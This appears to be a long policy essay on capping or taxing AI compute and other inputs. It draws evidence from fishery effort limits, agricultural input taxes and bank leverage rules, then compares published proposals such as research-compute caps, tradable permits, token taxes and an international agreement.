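Even if the gap between open and closed models stays constant, the risk may not. The UK institute recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, they will make a similar jump, and anyone will be able to download them without the closed models' safeguards. Limiting the trailing developers' chips may delay that jump, but its size depends on developers whom the export controls don't restrict.

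The thresholds could at least have produced data on how much developers' use of compute varied from year to year, because the 2023 order required regular reports of training runs and large computing clusters. But the United States stopped collecting the reports after 15 months.

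## Evidence from fishing, farming and banking

Rules on AI compute are recent and keep changing, but regulators in fishing, farming and banking have dealt for decades with harms that depend on several inputs. Economists have had time to study what happens when a rule covers only one input.

### Smaller engines and longer nets

In 1984 the regulator of Australia's northern prawn fishery began to limit the size of fishing boats with "A-units". An owner needed one unit for each cubic metre of hull and one for each kilowatt of engine power. The government bought units back from owners willing to sell, and later made every owner surrender some of the rest. By 1993 the fleet had shrunk from 216 boats to 132.

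The limit did not cover nets. Owners measure a trawl net by the length of its headrope, the rope along the top of the net's mouth. *Development of methods and information to support the assessment of economic performance* (Kompas, Grafton and colleagues, 2009) found that the average headrope grew longer through most of the 1990s while A-units fell.

They also estimated the boats' technical efficiency, which is a boat's catch as a percentage of the most it could have caught with the same engine, net and days at sea. They found that maximum by fitting a "stochastic frontier" to the catches of many boats. A boat can fall short of the frontier through bad luck or inefficiency. The method can separate the two because luck both raises and lowers catches, whereas inefficiency only lowers them.

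The data cover 138 boats, which landed almost 40% of the banana prawn catch each year. Average efficiency fell from 75.1% in 1994 to 68.2% in 2000. If efficiency had stayed at its 1994 level, the same boats, nets and days at sea would have produced about 10% more prawns in 2000.

A 1% increase in engine power raises the largest possible catch by 0.38%, and a 1% longer headrope raises it by 0.44%. An owner who gave up 10% of a boat's engine power could therefore restore the largest possible catch with a headrope about 9.5% longer. The actual catch would recover less, because boats with longer nets tended to be less efficient, and boats with bigger hulls and engines more efficient. The limit on boats led owners to expand their nets instead, but nets were a poor substitute for boat size and power.

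Kompas and colleagues blame the limit for the fall in efficiency. But they had no similar fishery without a limit for comparison, and managers suspected that prawns were becoming scarcer in the 1990s, which would also have reduced catches. The differences between boats are better evidence than the trend, since they link inefficiency to the mix of inputs that the limit encouraged. This is evidence of waste rather than harm, because biologists had not shown conclusively that catching more banana prawns in one year left fewer for later years.

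Better equipment and knowledge also undid the limits. In 1987 the regulator made boats tow two nets instead of four, which reduced fishing power, the average boat's ability to catch prawns in a day. Other improvements made up for the loss within four years. Between 1998 and 2002, total days at sea fell by 45%. Fishing power had grown by about 6.7% a year from 1970 to 1998, and at that rate it would cancel the cut in about nine years. However, Kompas and colleagues use a rate of 2 to 2.4% a year when they model tiger prawns, and at that rate growth would take 25 to 30 years to cancel the cut.

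Algorithmic progress is much faster than growth in fishing power. On the estimates given earlier, it would offset the halving of a compute cap in 5 to 21 months. Growth in fishing power, even at the higher of the two rates, would take almost 11 years to offset a halving of days at sea.

In 2000 the regulator replaced the limit on hulls and engines with a limit on headropes, using units that owners could trade. Kompas (2001), in *Catch, Efficiency and Management*, warned that the change might reduce fishing by less than planned. Owners would have to cut back on headrope, the input they were using least efficiently, so each boat would get more out of what it had left. They would also be free to buy bigger boats and engines. The point about efficiency also applies to a compute cap if developers waste compute before it starts.

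The regulator kept tightening its limits, cutting headropes by a quarter in 2002 and again in 2005, and a restructuring scheme in 2006 removed 45% of the boat permits. The fishery did not collapse. According to WhichFish's *Moreton Bay Bug*, it now has 52 boats, which together fish about 7,500 days a year, and it has held a Marine Stewardship Council certificate for its main prawn species since 2012. Input limits seem to have worked in the end, after decades of tightening and payments to owners who left. Kompas and colleagues concluded that input limits never hold fishing power down for long, which may be true of each limit taken alone.

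Inference compute resembles the nets in this case, because an inspector with enough access could measure both. Algorithms are more like a skipper's knowledge of where prawns gather, which nobody can count or confiscate. But boat owners usually took months or years to change their equipment, while a developer can move chips from training to inference within hours. Overfishing also does its damage gradually. When scientists reported a serious decline in brown tiger prawns in 1986, the regulator still had time to respond, whereas a regulator facing a sudden AI catastrophe would not.

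### Limiting the catch or the days at sea

A fishery regulator can also cap the catch and let owners choose their boats, nets and days at sea. Kompas, Che and Grafton (2008), in *Fisheries Instrument Choice under Uncertainty*, compared this with a cap on fishing effort, measured in standard boat-days. They modelled tiger prawns in the same fishery over 50 years, using data from 1971 to 2000.

In the model, nobody knows in advance how many young prawns a year's spawning will produce or how much a boat will catch in a day. Under an effort cap, an unexpectedly high catch per day leads to overfishing, which leaves fewer prawns to breed and makes later fishing more expensive. Under a catch cap, boats stop when they reach the limit, however many days that takes. But in a poor breeding year, a catch cap lets boats take too large a share of the prawns.

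The better rule depends on which relationship is steadier. In this fishery the catch per day was harder to predict than breeding, so the catch cap did better. Its expected profit was about A$13 million higher for the whole fishery, or A$2,200 per boat per year. The 2009 report gives a similar comparison, with future profits discounted at 3% a year.

| | Catch cap | Effort cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit without uncertainty (A$ million) | 365 | 365 |
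| Expected profit with uncertainty (A$ million) | 328 | 316 |
| Standard deviation of profit (A$ million) | 21 | 79 |
| Average yearly catch (tonnes) | 2,020 | 2,060 |
| Average stock (million prawns) | 320 | 315 |

Fishers' expected profit is only 4% higher under the catch cap, but the spread of their profits is about a quarter as wide. The comparison doesn't include an equivalent figure for the stock of prawns, which is closer to the harm a regulator wants to prevent.

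The model also assumes that owners cannot respond to an effort cap by making each day more productive, as they did throughout the 1990s. Allowing for that would favour the catch cap. But the model also leaves out a problem with catch caps called "high-grading", in which fishers throw back small or low-value fish to save their quota for more valuable ones. The fish they throw back often die, so a cap on landings does not fully limit the number killed. Kompas and colleagues expect little high-grading because prawns vary little in value.

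Other fisheries give less clear results. *Output versus input controls under uncertainty* (Yamazaki, Kompas and Grafton, 2008) found that neither rule is always better. The choice depended on how much the regulator disliked risk and how it weighed profits against the size of the fish stock. The published article used growth, harvest and effort functions estimated from one of the world's largest fisheries. For tiger prawns, the catch cap gave a higher average profit with less variation, so a regulator concerned only with profit would not have had to trade average profit against risk.

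A catch cap also has to be tight enough to restrict fishing. In Australia's south east trawl fishery, the regulator tried limits on hulls and engines in 1986 and added tradable catch quotas in 1992. Owners with quotas do not have to race one another for a share of the total catch, and trading quotas saved them money. But the regulator set many of the quotas too high. In 2007 fishers caught less than the limit for every species and left almost a third of the total quota uncaught. They caught only 28% of the quota for redfish, a species that scientists had classed as overfished.

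The AI equivalent of a catch cap is a limit on danger itself, such as Gan's ceiling on the monthly hazard. It would cover every input, including better algorithms. Inspectors can weigh prawns at the dock, but no comparable measurement exists for the danger from an AI system. Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest, but a developer can pass them by hiding or failing to find what a model can do. The prawn results favour limiting the outcome when the link between input and outcome is hard to predict, provided someone can measure the outcome.

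### Taxing water or fertiliser

Nitrate pollution begins when water carries nitrogen below a crop's roots and into the groundwater. Irrigation and fertiliser each make the other more damaging, because little nitrogen reaches the groundwater unless the soil holds a surplus and there is water to carry it down. A regulator cannot easily measure what seeps out of each field, so taxing the inputs is more practical than taxing the pollution.

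Larson, Helfand and House (1996), in *Second-Best Tax Policies to Reduce Nonpoint Source Pollution*, considered which input a regulator should tax if it could tax only one. For lettuce grown in California's Salinas Valley, they found that water was a better choice than nitrogen. A water tax alone came close to the result of taxing both, while a nitrogen tax alone was a much more expensive way to reduce nitrate pollution. Fertiliser costs little compared with the value of a lettuce crop, so growers have little reason to use less of it unless the tax is very high.

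An invented example shows how the loss from taxing only one input arises. Suppose that cutting water by *w* and nitrogen by *n* costs a grower

w²/2 + n²/2 + ωwn,

where *ω* is the same interaction term as in Ambec and Coria's model. It is negative for complements, such as water and nitrogen when a drier crop can use less fertiliser. Each unit of water cut prevents 2 units of nitrate, each unit of nitrogen cut prevents 1, and the regulator wants to prevent 10.

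With *ω* = −0.5, a tax that cuts water by 4 units also leads the grower to cut nitrogen by 2. Together these cuts prevent the required 10 units of nitrate, at a cost of 6. A tax on nitrogen alone has to cut nitrogen by 5, which leads the grower to cut water by 2.5, at a cost of 9.4. The table gives the grower's cost in three cases, excluding tax payments.

| Interaction | Both inputs taxed | Only water taxed | Only nitrogen taxed |
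|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (*ω* = −0.5) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| None (*ω* = 0) | 10.0 | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| Substitutes (*ω* = 0.5) | 12.5 | 16.7 | Cannot meet the target |

Taxing only water costs 12% more than taxing both inputs when they are complements, and 33% more when they are substitutes. Taxing the wrong input costs much more. In the bottom row, the grower uses half a unit more water for each unit of nitrogen given up, and the extra water adds as much nitrate as the cut prevents, so no tax on nitrogen alone can reduce the pollution.

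A tax on training compute alone would therefore work best if training were the more dangerous input and a complement to inference. Training probably becomes a complement over several years, so leaving inference untaxed would weaken a lasting tax less than a temporary one. However, total compute also varies more under a tax when the inputs are complements.

Variability matters less for nitrate because it can take years to reach a well, so the average over many seasons matters more than one bad year. Water and fertiliser are also fairly easy to observe, through meters and sales records, so a regulator could tax both if taxing one was not enough. But when a harm is sudden and depends on algorithms, a single bad event can matter more than the average, and the algorithms are harder to observe. The lettuce result also comes from a model of how growers would respond to the taxes, not from observing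 growers who paid them.

### Bank capital and riskier assets

A bank pays for its loans and securities partly with its owners' money, called capital, and partly with borrowed money such as deposits. It fails when its losses exceed its capital. A leverage limit sets the minimum capital a bank must hold for each dollar of assets. This caps how much the bank can own with a given amount of capital, but the bank can still choose how risky those assets are.

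In *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk*, Koehn and Santomero (1980) modeled how a bank might respond to a tighter limit on borrowing. They assumed that the bank's owners dislike risk but will accept some for a higher return. A tighter limit reduces the return on the owners' capital, and they may make up for this by buying riskier assets. If they shift far enough, the bank becomes more likely to fail than before.

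The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that the yearly return on a bank's assets follows a normal distribution, and that the bank fails if losses use up all its capital.

| Capital, as a share of assets | Average return on assets | Standard deviation of return | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.13% |
| 8% | 1% | 2% | 0.0003% |
| 8% | 1.25% | 3% | 0.10% |
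| 8% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.88% |

If the bank keeps the same assets, raising its capital from 5% to 8% makes failure almost impossible. If it moves to assets whose returns vary 50% more, nearly all of that benefit disappears. If the returns vary twice as much, the bank becomes more than six times as likely to fail as it was before the capital increase.

Koehn and Santomero found that stricter capital requirements could raise or lower banks' average chance of failure, but would widen the differences between banks. Cautious owners change their assets only a little, so their banks become safer. Less cautious owners change theirs more, and their banks may become more dangerous. A rule that makes the average bank safer could therefore make the riskiest banks more dangerous. Similarly, a compute cap might have the least effect on the AI developers most willing to take risks with the inputs it leaves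 uncapped.

Kim and Santomero (1988), in *Risk in Banking and Capital Regulation*, used the same kind of model and proposed to fix the problem by requiring more capital for riskier assets. International regulators adopted a rough version of this in the Basel Accord the same year. A similar rule for AI would count a unit of compute more heavily when a developer used it in a more dangerous way. The weights would be hard to set, because giving a use too low a weight would encourage more of that use.

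In *A Reexamination of Mean-Variance Analysis of Bank Capital Regulation*, Keeley and Furlong (1990) made the more basic objection that the earlier models ignored deposit insurance, under which the government repays depositors when a bank fails. The owners keep all the gains from a gamble but can lose no more than their capital, so a bank with little capital has a strong reason to gamble.

Suppose a bank with 100 of assets can take a bet that wins or loses 10 with equal odds. With capital of 4, the owners gain 10 or lose 4, so the bet is worth 3 to them on average. With capital of 8, they gain 10 or lose 8, so it is worth only 1. With capital of 10 or more, it is worth nothing. More capital therefore reduces the temptation to take risks, which is the opposite of Koehn and Santomero's effect. A compute cap does not change developers' incentives in this way, because it does not make them pay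 for more of the harm they cause. Legal liability or compulsory insurance would be closer to bank capital in that respect.

Theory allows both effects, so only evidence from real banks can show which is larger. In *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018) studied a leverage rule that American regulators completed in 2014 for the largest banks, comparing these banks with others that the rule did not cover. The covered banks moved into riskier securities with higher returns, much as Koehn and Santomero had predicted. But their overall risk did not rise, apparently because the banks closest to the limit also borrowed much less.

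Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) reached a similar conclusion for European banks in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*. Banks constrained by the limit took somewhat more risk, but their extra capital more than offset it. Together, the two papers are good evidence that leakage into an unrestricted input can occur without cancelling the benefit of a limit. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the American rule was developed in years without a banking crisis, when nobody could see whether the riskier securities would all lose value together.

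Of the three fields, banking is the most similar to AI in the kind of harm it can do. A bank can look sound for years and then fail within days, and its failure can bring down others. The unregulated input also adjusts quickly, since a bank can sell one bond and buy another in an afternoon. Regulators can see which securities a bank holds but find it much harder to judge their risk. AI regulators would have the same problem with inference compute, which they might be able to measure without knowing what the model was doing.

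A bank's capital also protects it against losses whatever their cause. If inference raises risk more than expected, a cap on training compute limits the increase only when risk is the product of the two, and even then the cap provides no money to pay for the damage.

The banks in the American study began to buy riskier securities almost as soon as regulators completed the rule in 2014, although it did not take effect until 2018. If a government announced a cap on training compute several years ahead, developers might adjust just as early, by stockpiling chips, redesigning their algorithms or finishing their largest training runs before the cap began.

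## Proposals for caps and taxes on AI inputs

Every published proposal to cap or tax the inputs to AI covers some inputs but not others. A proposal's effect depends on how easily developers can replace a covered input with an uncovered one. It also depends on who bears the consequences of an unexpected boom in demand, which fall on developers under a fixed cap and on the public under a fixed tax.

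### A cap, a rising tax and a backstop

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining a cap with a tax. Calero is unsure that a slowdown will ever be desirable, but wants governments to have the tools ready. His plan puts a hard cap on the research compute each company may use in a year. Below the cap, companies pay a tax whose rate rises with the amount of compute they use. The tax starts at a level of use high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap limits the compute in any single training run.

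Calero targets research compute because companies make most of their algorithmic progress with it. He estimates that final training runs use about a tenth of research compute, which matches the figure given earlier for OpenAI, so a rule on final runs alone would leave about nine-tenths unrestricted. He admits that his evidence is thin, consisting of one estimate for one company in one year and financial disclosures from smaller Chinese companies.

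The limit on single runs closes a gap in the main cap. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute a year, 10 of them on its final training run. A cap of 50 halves that total, but the company could put all 50 units into one run, five times larger than before. That would equal 11 to 15 months of algorithmic progress at the rates given earlier (3.5 to 6 times a year). The limit on single runs also slows progress immediately, while a limit on experiments takes longer.

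The tax is for harms that grow gradually, such as disruption that society needs time to adapt to. Suppose another unit of research compute is worth 16 − *x* to a company in a normal year, 20 − *x* in a boom and 12 − *x* in a slump, where *x* is the number of units it already uses. Under a flat tax of 4 per unit, it uses 12 units in a normal year, 16 in a boom and 8 in a slump. If the tax instead starts after the first 8 units and rises by 1 with each further unit, it uses 12, 14 and 10. Adding a cap of 13 units removes one more unit in the boom. The developer and the public therefore share the effects of an unexpected boom up to the cap, and the developer bears the rest.

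Calero argues that caps suit harms with a sharp threshold, such as losing control of an AI system. This holds only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. If it were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each extra unit would add the same one-percentage-point chance of disaster, so the damage slope would be zero and Weitzman's rule would favour a tax. Calero accepts that nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin, and wants the cap to rise slowly enough for tests to detect them as they appear. That is a better argument for a cap, because testing takes time however much developers would pay to go faster.

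The plan does not cap most inference, so a company at its cap would probably move spare chips to serving customers. Calero notes that company-level caps would also constrain only the leaders, which lets followers catch up, and that published research spreads between companies anyway. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Calero suggests that a cap on the whole field might also be needed.

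### The compute overhang

A limit on AI can create a compute overhang, a gap between the systems developers are allowed to build and those they could quickly build if the limit ended. Suppose a government bans models above a certain capability. During the ban, algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to one of the earlier estimates, and chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The cost of reaching the banned capability would then fall by a factor of about 2 during a six-month pause and about 21 during a two-year pause.

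Calero sees two dangers in this. While the ban lasts, more companies and countries can afford to break it, and each would gain more by doing so. When it ends, developers may advance faster than they would have without it. He therefore opposes short pauses like the one proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. A pause that ends too early gives no extra time at the stage when preparation is most useful, and the faster progress afterwards may shorten that stage. Gan's simulation is a partial counterexample, since fast progress after an early pause reduced the time the lab spent operating dangerous models.

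A cap that rises over time releases some of the overhang. A tax does too, because companies will pay more for compute as it becomes more valuable to them, but the tax then slows them less each year. A cap on research compute should create a smaller overhang than a cap on training runs, because it also slows progress in algorithms. If a limit lasted several years, weaker demand might slow chip progress as well, but Calero is not confident about this.

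### Relabelling compute and splitting companies

A company can evade a limit on research compute by describing research as something else. Calero suggests roughly estimating research compute by subtracting the compute used for inference from the total a company owns. This fails if the company labels its experiments as inference. A large training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason for his limit on single runs. For ambiguous uses, such as generating synthetic data, he would count any compute that the company controls and that benefits its research.

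Even honest companies may disagree about a developer's total number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that cloud companies run some developers' models on chips the developers may be unable to move to research, and that it is debatable whether these chips count as the developers' own. Suppose a developer has 60 chips for research and 40 for customers, and a cloud partner runs the developer's model on 20 more. Research is 60% of the total without the partner's chips and 50% with them, a difference that would matter a great deal under a rule about the share of chips used for research.

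A company can get around any per-company allowance by splitting up. In the earlier example, a company using 12 units pays tax on 4, but two companies that each use 6 pay nothing. Splitting also doubles the combined cap from 13 to 26. Calero says regulators would have to prevent such splits or count related companies together. A flat tax or a permit market with a fixed total would give companies no reason to split.

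### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes limiting capability research by reserving compute for other uses. The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would require at least 70% of compute to go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. An alternative would let companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The most demanding option is a ceiling on risk, such as 1% a month, enforced by outside assessors.

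The project would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions, so that auditors wouldn't have to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, making the results less relevant. The project suggests starting with a 5% minimum and raising it once the publication rules work.

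A developer could get around a minimum share for customers by selling inference to an outside firm that uses it to produce training data, then buying the data back. The project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and give auditors the same access as employees.

The shares also tie capability research to customer demand. For each unit of capability research, a company must supply 14 units of inference to customers and do 5 units of safety research. A surge in demand therefore lets it do more capability research, just when a regulator might want less. When demand is weak, the company has a reason to sell inference below cost to protect its research. An absolute cap like Calero's would avoid both problems, but would give companies no reason to spend more on safety.

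The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly describes pacing as moving compute and researchers from risky work to inference or safer research. It notes that even with pacing, capabilities could improve much faster than they do today. American rules would not bind foreign developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It also expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers, because they learn from American models.

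### Tradable permits for training and inference

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs, divided into permits that developers can trade. An independent evaluation would determine how many permits each developer needs per unit of compute, so that better safeguards reduce the cost of a training run.

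This weighting answers Calero's objection to ordinary permits, which is that an operation used for frontier research is more dangerous than one at a start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it. But the weighting works only if the weights are accurate. Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits, and a careful developer needs 0.8 of a permit per unit of compute while a careless one needs 2. The permits cover 125 units if the careful developer buys them all and 50 if the careless one does. If evaluators rate a developer at 0.8 when it deserves 1.6, its permits allow twice the intended risk.

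Christoph accepts that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run, and that monitoring could be used for surveillance. His scheme also exempts inference and small experiments. He points out that Europe's carbon market began with too many permits and a price crash, but that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose limiting inference but not training. They want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent catastrophes. Companies would receive allowances for free, because charging might drive them abroad. Companies that use less energy per operation could sell their spare allowances.

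Their proof that the scheme reduces computing depends on the price of allowances. If an operation costs *a*, an allowance for it costs *b*, and *k* describes how quickly extra operations improve performance, a company's use falls from

(k/a)^(1/(k+1))

to

(k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

When *k* and *a* equal 1 and *b* equals 3, use falls by half. A tax of 3 would have the same effect, and the number of allowances does not appear in the result. The proof therefore shows that a higher price reduces use, but not that the cap would raise the price.

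The allowances also limit electricity use rather than the number of operations. A company that halved the energy it needed per operation could run twice as many operations with the same allowances. That would serve Bornstein and Bedi's aims, but the scheme might also make inference cheaper and more plentiful, which would be a problem for a regulator worried about misuse.

### Taxes on tokens and training data

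A token tax is a charge on the text that a model processes or produces for customers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes one to replace tax revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers. Governments would collect it where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Sales between businesses would be exempt.

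The tax would miss some of the inference that matters most for catastrophic risk. A developer would owe nothing for running its own models to speed up its research, because it does not sell those tokens. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would also escape the tax. Irwin and colleagues treat open-weight models as an unsolved problem and suggest that governments register advanced chips. Outsiders cannot easily count tokens when a model's reasoning is hidden from customers, so reliable audits would currently need access to the model itself.

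Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations because doubling a model's efficiency would halve the tax per answer on operations but leave the tax on tokens unchanged. However, they define their tax as a percentage of the price, so unlike a fixed charge per token, it would also fall if competition forced the developer to pass its savings on to customers.

Calero would tax inference at a rate that rises with a model's capability if evidence showed that the most capable models were replacing workers. He doubts that a flat token tax would do much about misalignment, because the danger comes mainly from more capable models rather than wider use. Customers would also switch to open-weight models if the tax were too high.

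Sammet and Wale made an early proposal to tax training data. Their tax is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, with different rates for different kinds of data and an exemption for small projects. In their example, the tax on a model the size of GPT-3 would be $1 billion, 200 times the cost of training it. Because training compute grows with the same product, the proposal is close to a tax on compute. The main difference is that developers could reduce their tax by choosing better data and training on it more times.

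Because the tax is proportional, dividing the training into stages does not reduce it. If the tax rose with the square of the amount, one stage of 10 units would be taxed 100, while two stages of 5 units would be taxed only 50 in total. A reader of the proposal objected that the first company to build a more capable model creates most of the danger, while later companies that build similar models add little. The reader suggested taxing only models close to the frontier, or requiring permission to build them. Requiring permission is more practical for the perhaps five companies at the frontier than it would be for millions of motorists.

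### An agreement that also limits research

Some proposals rely mainly on limiting compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti helped write, would ban AI systems above a compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes blocking dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute.

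Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both the size of training runs and dangerous AI research, as in the regime Barnett describes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the training limits alone "a solid start".

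The ban on research would keep a training threshold useful for longer. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, the threshold has to fall by a factor of 12 over two years to block the same capability. If the ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would have to fall by a factor of only about 2.

Limits on research are hard to enforce. Calero warns that restricting work at companies, start-ups and universities would be costly and politically difficult, and Barnett's catalogue shows that many discoveries need little compute. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would combine legal prohibitions with several kinds of verification. Keeping track of chips would also help, because anyone who makes a discovery in secret still needs chips to use it, though fewer as algorithms improve. In the version of their proposal published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues acknowledge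 that new methods could weaken the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

An agreement could also leave many chips unused. The AI Futures Project warns that these could fuel very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed.

The table compares the main proposals. The last column shows who bears most of the effect when AI inputs unexpectedly become more valuable.

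| Proposal | What it limits | What it leaves free | Can the free inputs replace the limited one? | Who bears a boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calero | Research compute and single training runs | Most inference, research elsewhere | Partly, and chips can move to inference quickly | Developers, once they reach the cap |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | Share of compute for capability research | Total compute | Yes, a larger total allows more research | The public, as research grows with demand |
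| Christoph | Large training runs | Inference, small experiments | Partly | Developers, through permit prices |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Electricity for inference | Training, energy efficiency | Yes, through efficiency | Developers at first, through allowance prices |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final customers | Training, internal use, self-hosted models | Yes, for those able to host a model | The public, as use grows |
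| Sammet and Wale | Training data times model size | Inference, better data | Partly | The public, as training grows |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs and algorithmic research | Use of existing models | Partly, through longer inference | Developers and their customers |

### The case against a compute tax

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht (2026) argues that compute is one of the worst things a government could tax. Firms use it to produce other things, such as new drugs and weather forecasts. Under a standard result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, governments should tax final goods instead, because taxing what firms use in production makes the economy less efficient.

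That is a strong argument against a compute tax meant only to raise money. It does not rule out a tax that makes developers pay for the harm they cause to others, and Albrecht accepts that principle. But he doubts that compute does outsiders more harm than good, since one company's spending can make chips cheaper for everyone and lead to inventions elsewhere. He also distrusts arguments from side effects, because people can just assert that AI is wonderful or deadly. Supporters of a tax therefore need evidence of the harm, and the earlier sections contain very little that would help set a rate. A tax limited to frontier research would at least exempt weather forecasters.

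Albrecht also objects that a compute tax is a tax on capital, which discourages investment in data centres and which workers may end up paying through lower wages. For people who want to slow AI down, reducing investment is the purpose of the tax. Albrecht agrees it would do this, so the dispute is about whether slower progress is worth the cost.

He predicts that any legal definition of taxable compute will be so narrow that firms relabel their work, or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. Calero's threshold would exclude laptops and phones, and Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter and bill the use of their chips. Neither answer stops firms from disguising research as inference. A tax on all data-centre chips would solve this by covering every use, but it would also tax the harmless ones. A cap on research compute needs the same definitions as a tax on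 it, so the objection applies equally to both.

Albrecht expects companies to escape an American tax by moving training runs to places such as Canada or the Gulf states. They could escape an American cap the same way. Export controls on chips might limit how much compute they could move, but only while the United States controlled the supply.

His last objection is that the tax would raise too little to pay for a basic income. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using the revenue to pay for AI oversight, which would cost far less. The American standards agency NIST, for example, asked for $73 million for its AI work in 2027.

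### From proposals to legislation

The AI Futures Project says the American government could, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow frontier development. One reader of the project's post replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares or training runs, and estimated that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. A third noted that AI companies give auditors access voluntarily, so a company could withdraw it once an audit threatened its plans. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, and AI auditors would need one too.

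A tax might be quicker to pass than a cap. Faivre and Cen explain that Congress can pass major tax laws through a procedure called budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other contested bills need 60 of the 100 votes.

Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would levy a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. It would share out the profits from AI but would not charge developers for using more compute. Virginia's lawmakers have come closer to taxing an input. Faivre and Cen report that the state's legislature approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

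An electricity tax covers both training and inference, but developers can reduce it by using more efficient chips, and it may be too small to change their plans. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a $30,000 chip that drew one kilowatt, including cooling, continuously for four years, the tax would total about $1,800, or 6% of the chip's price.
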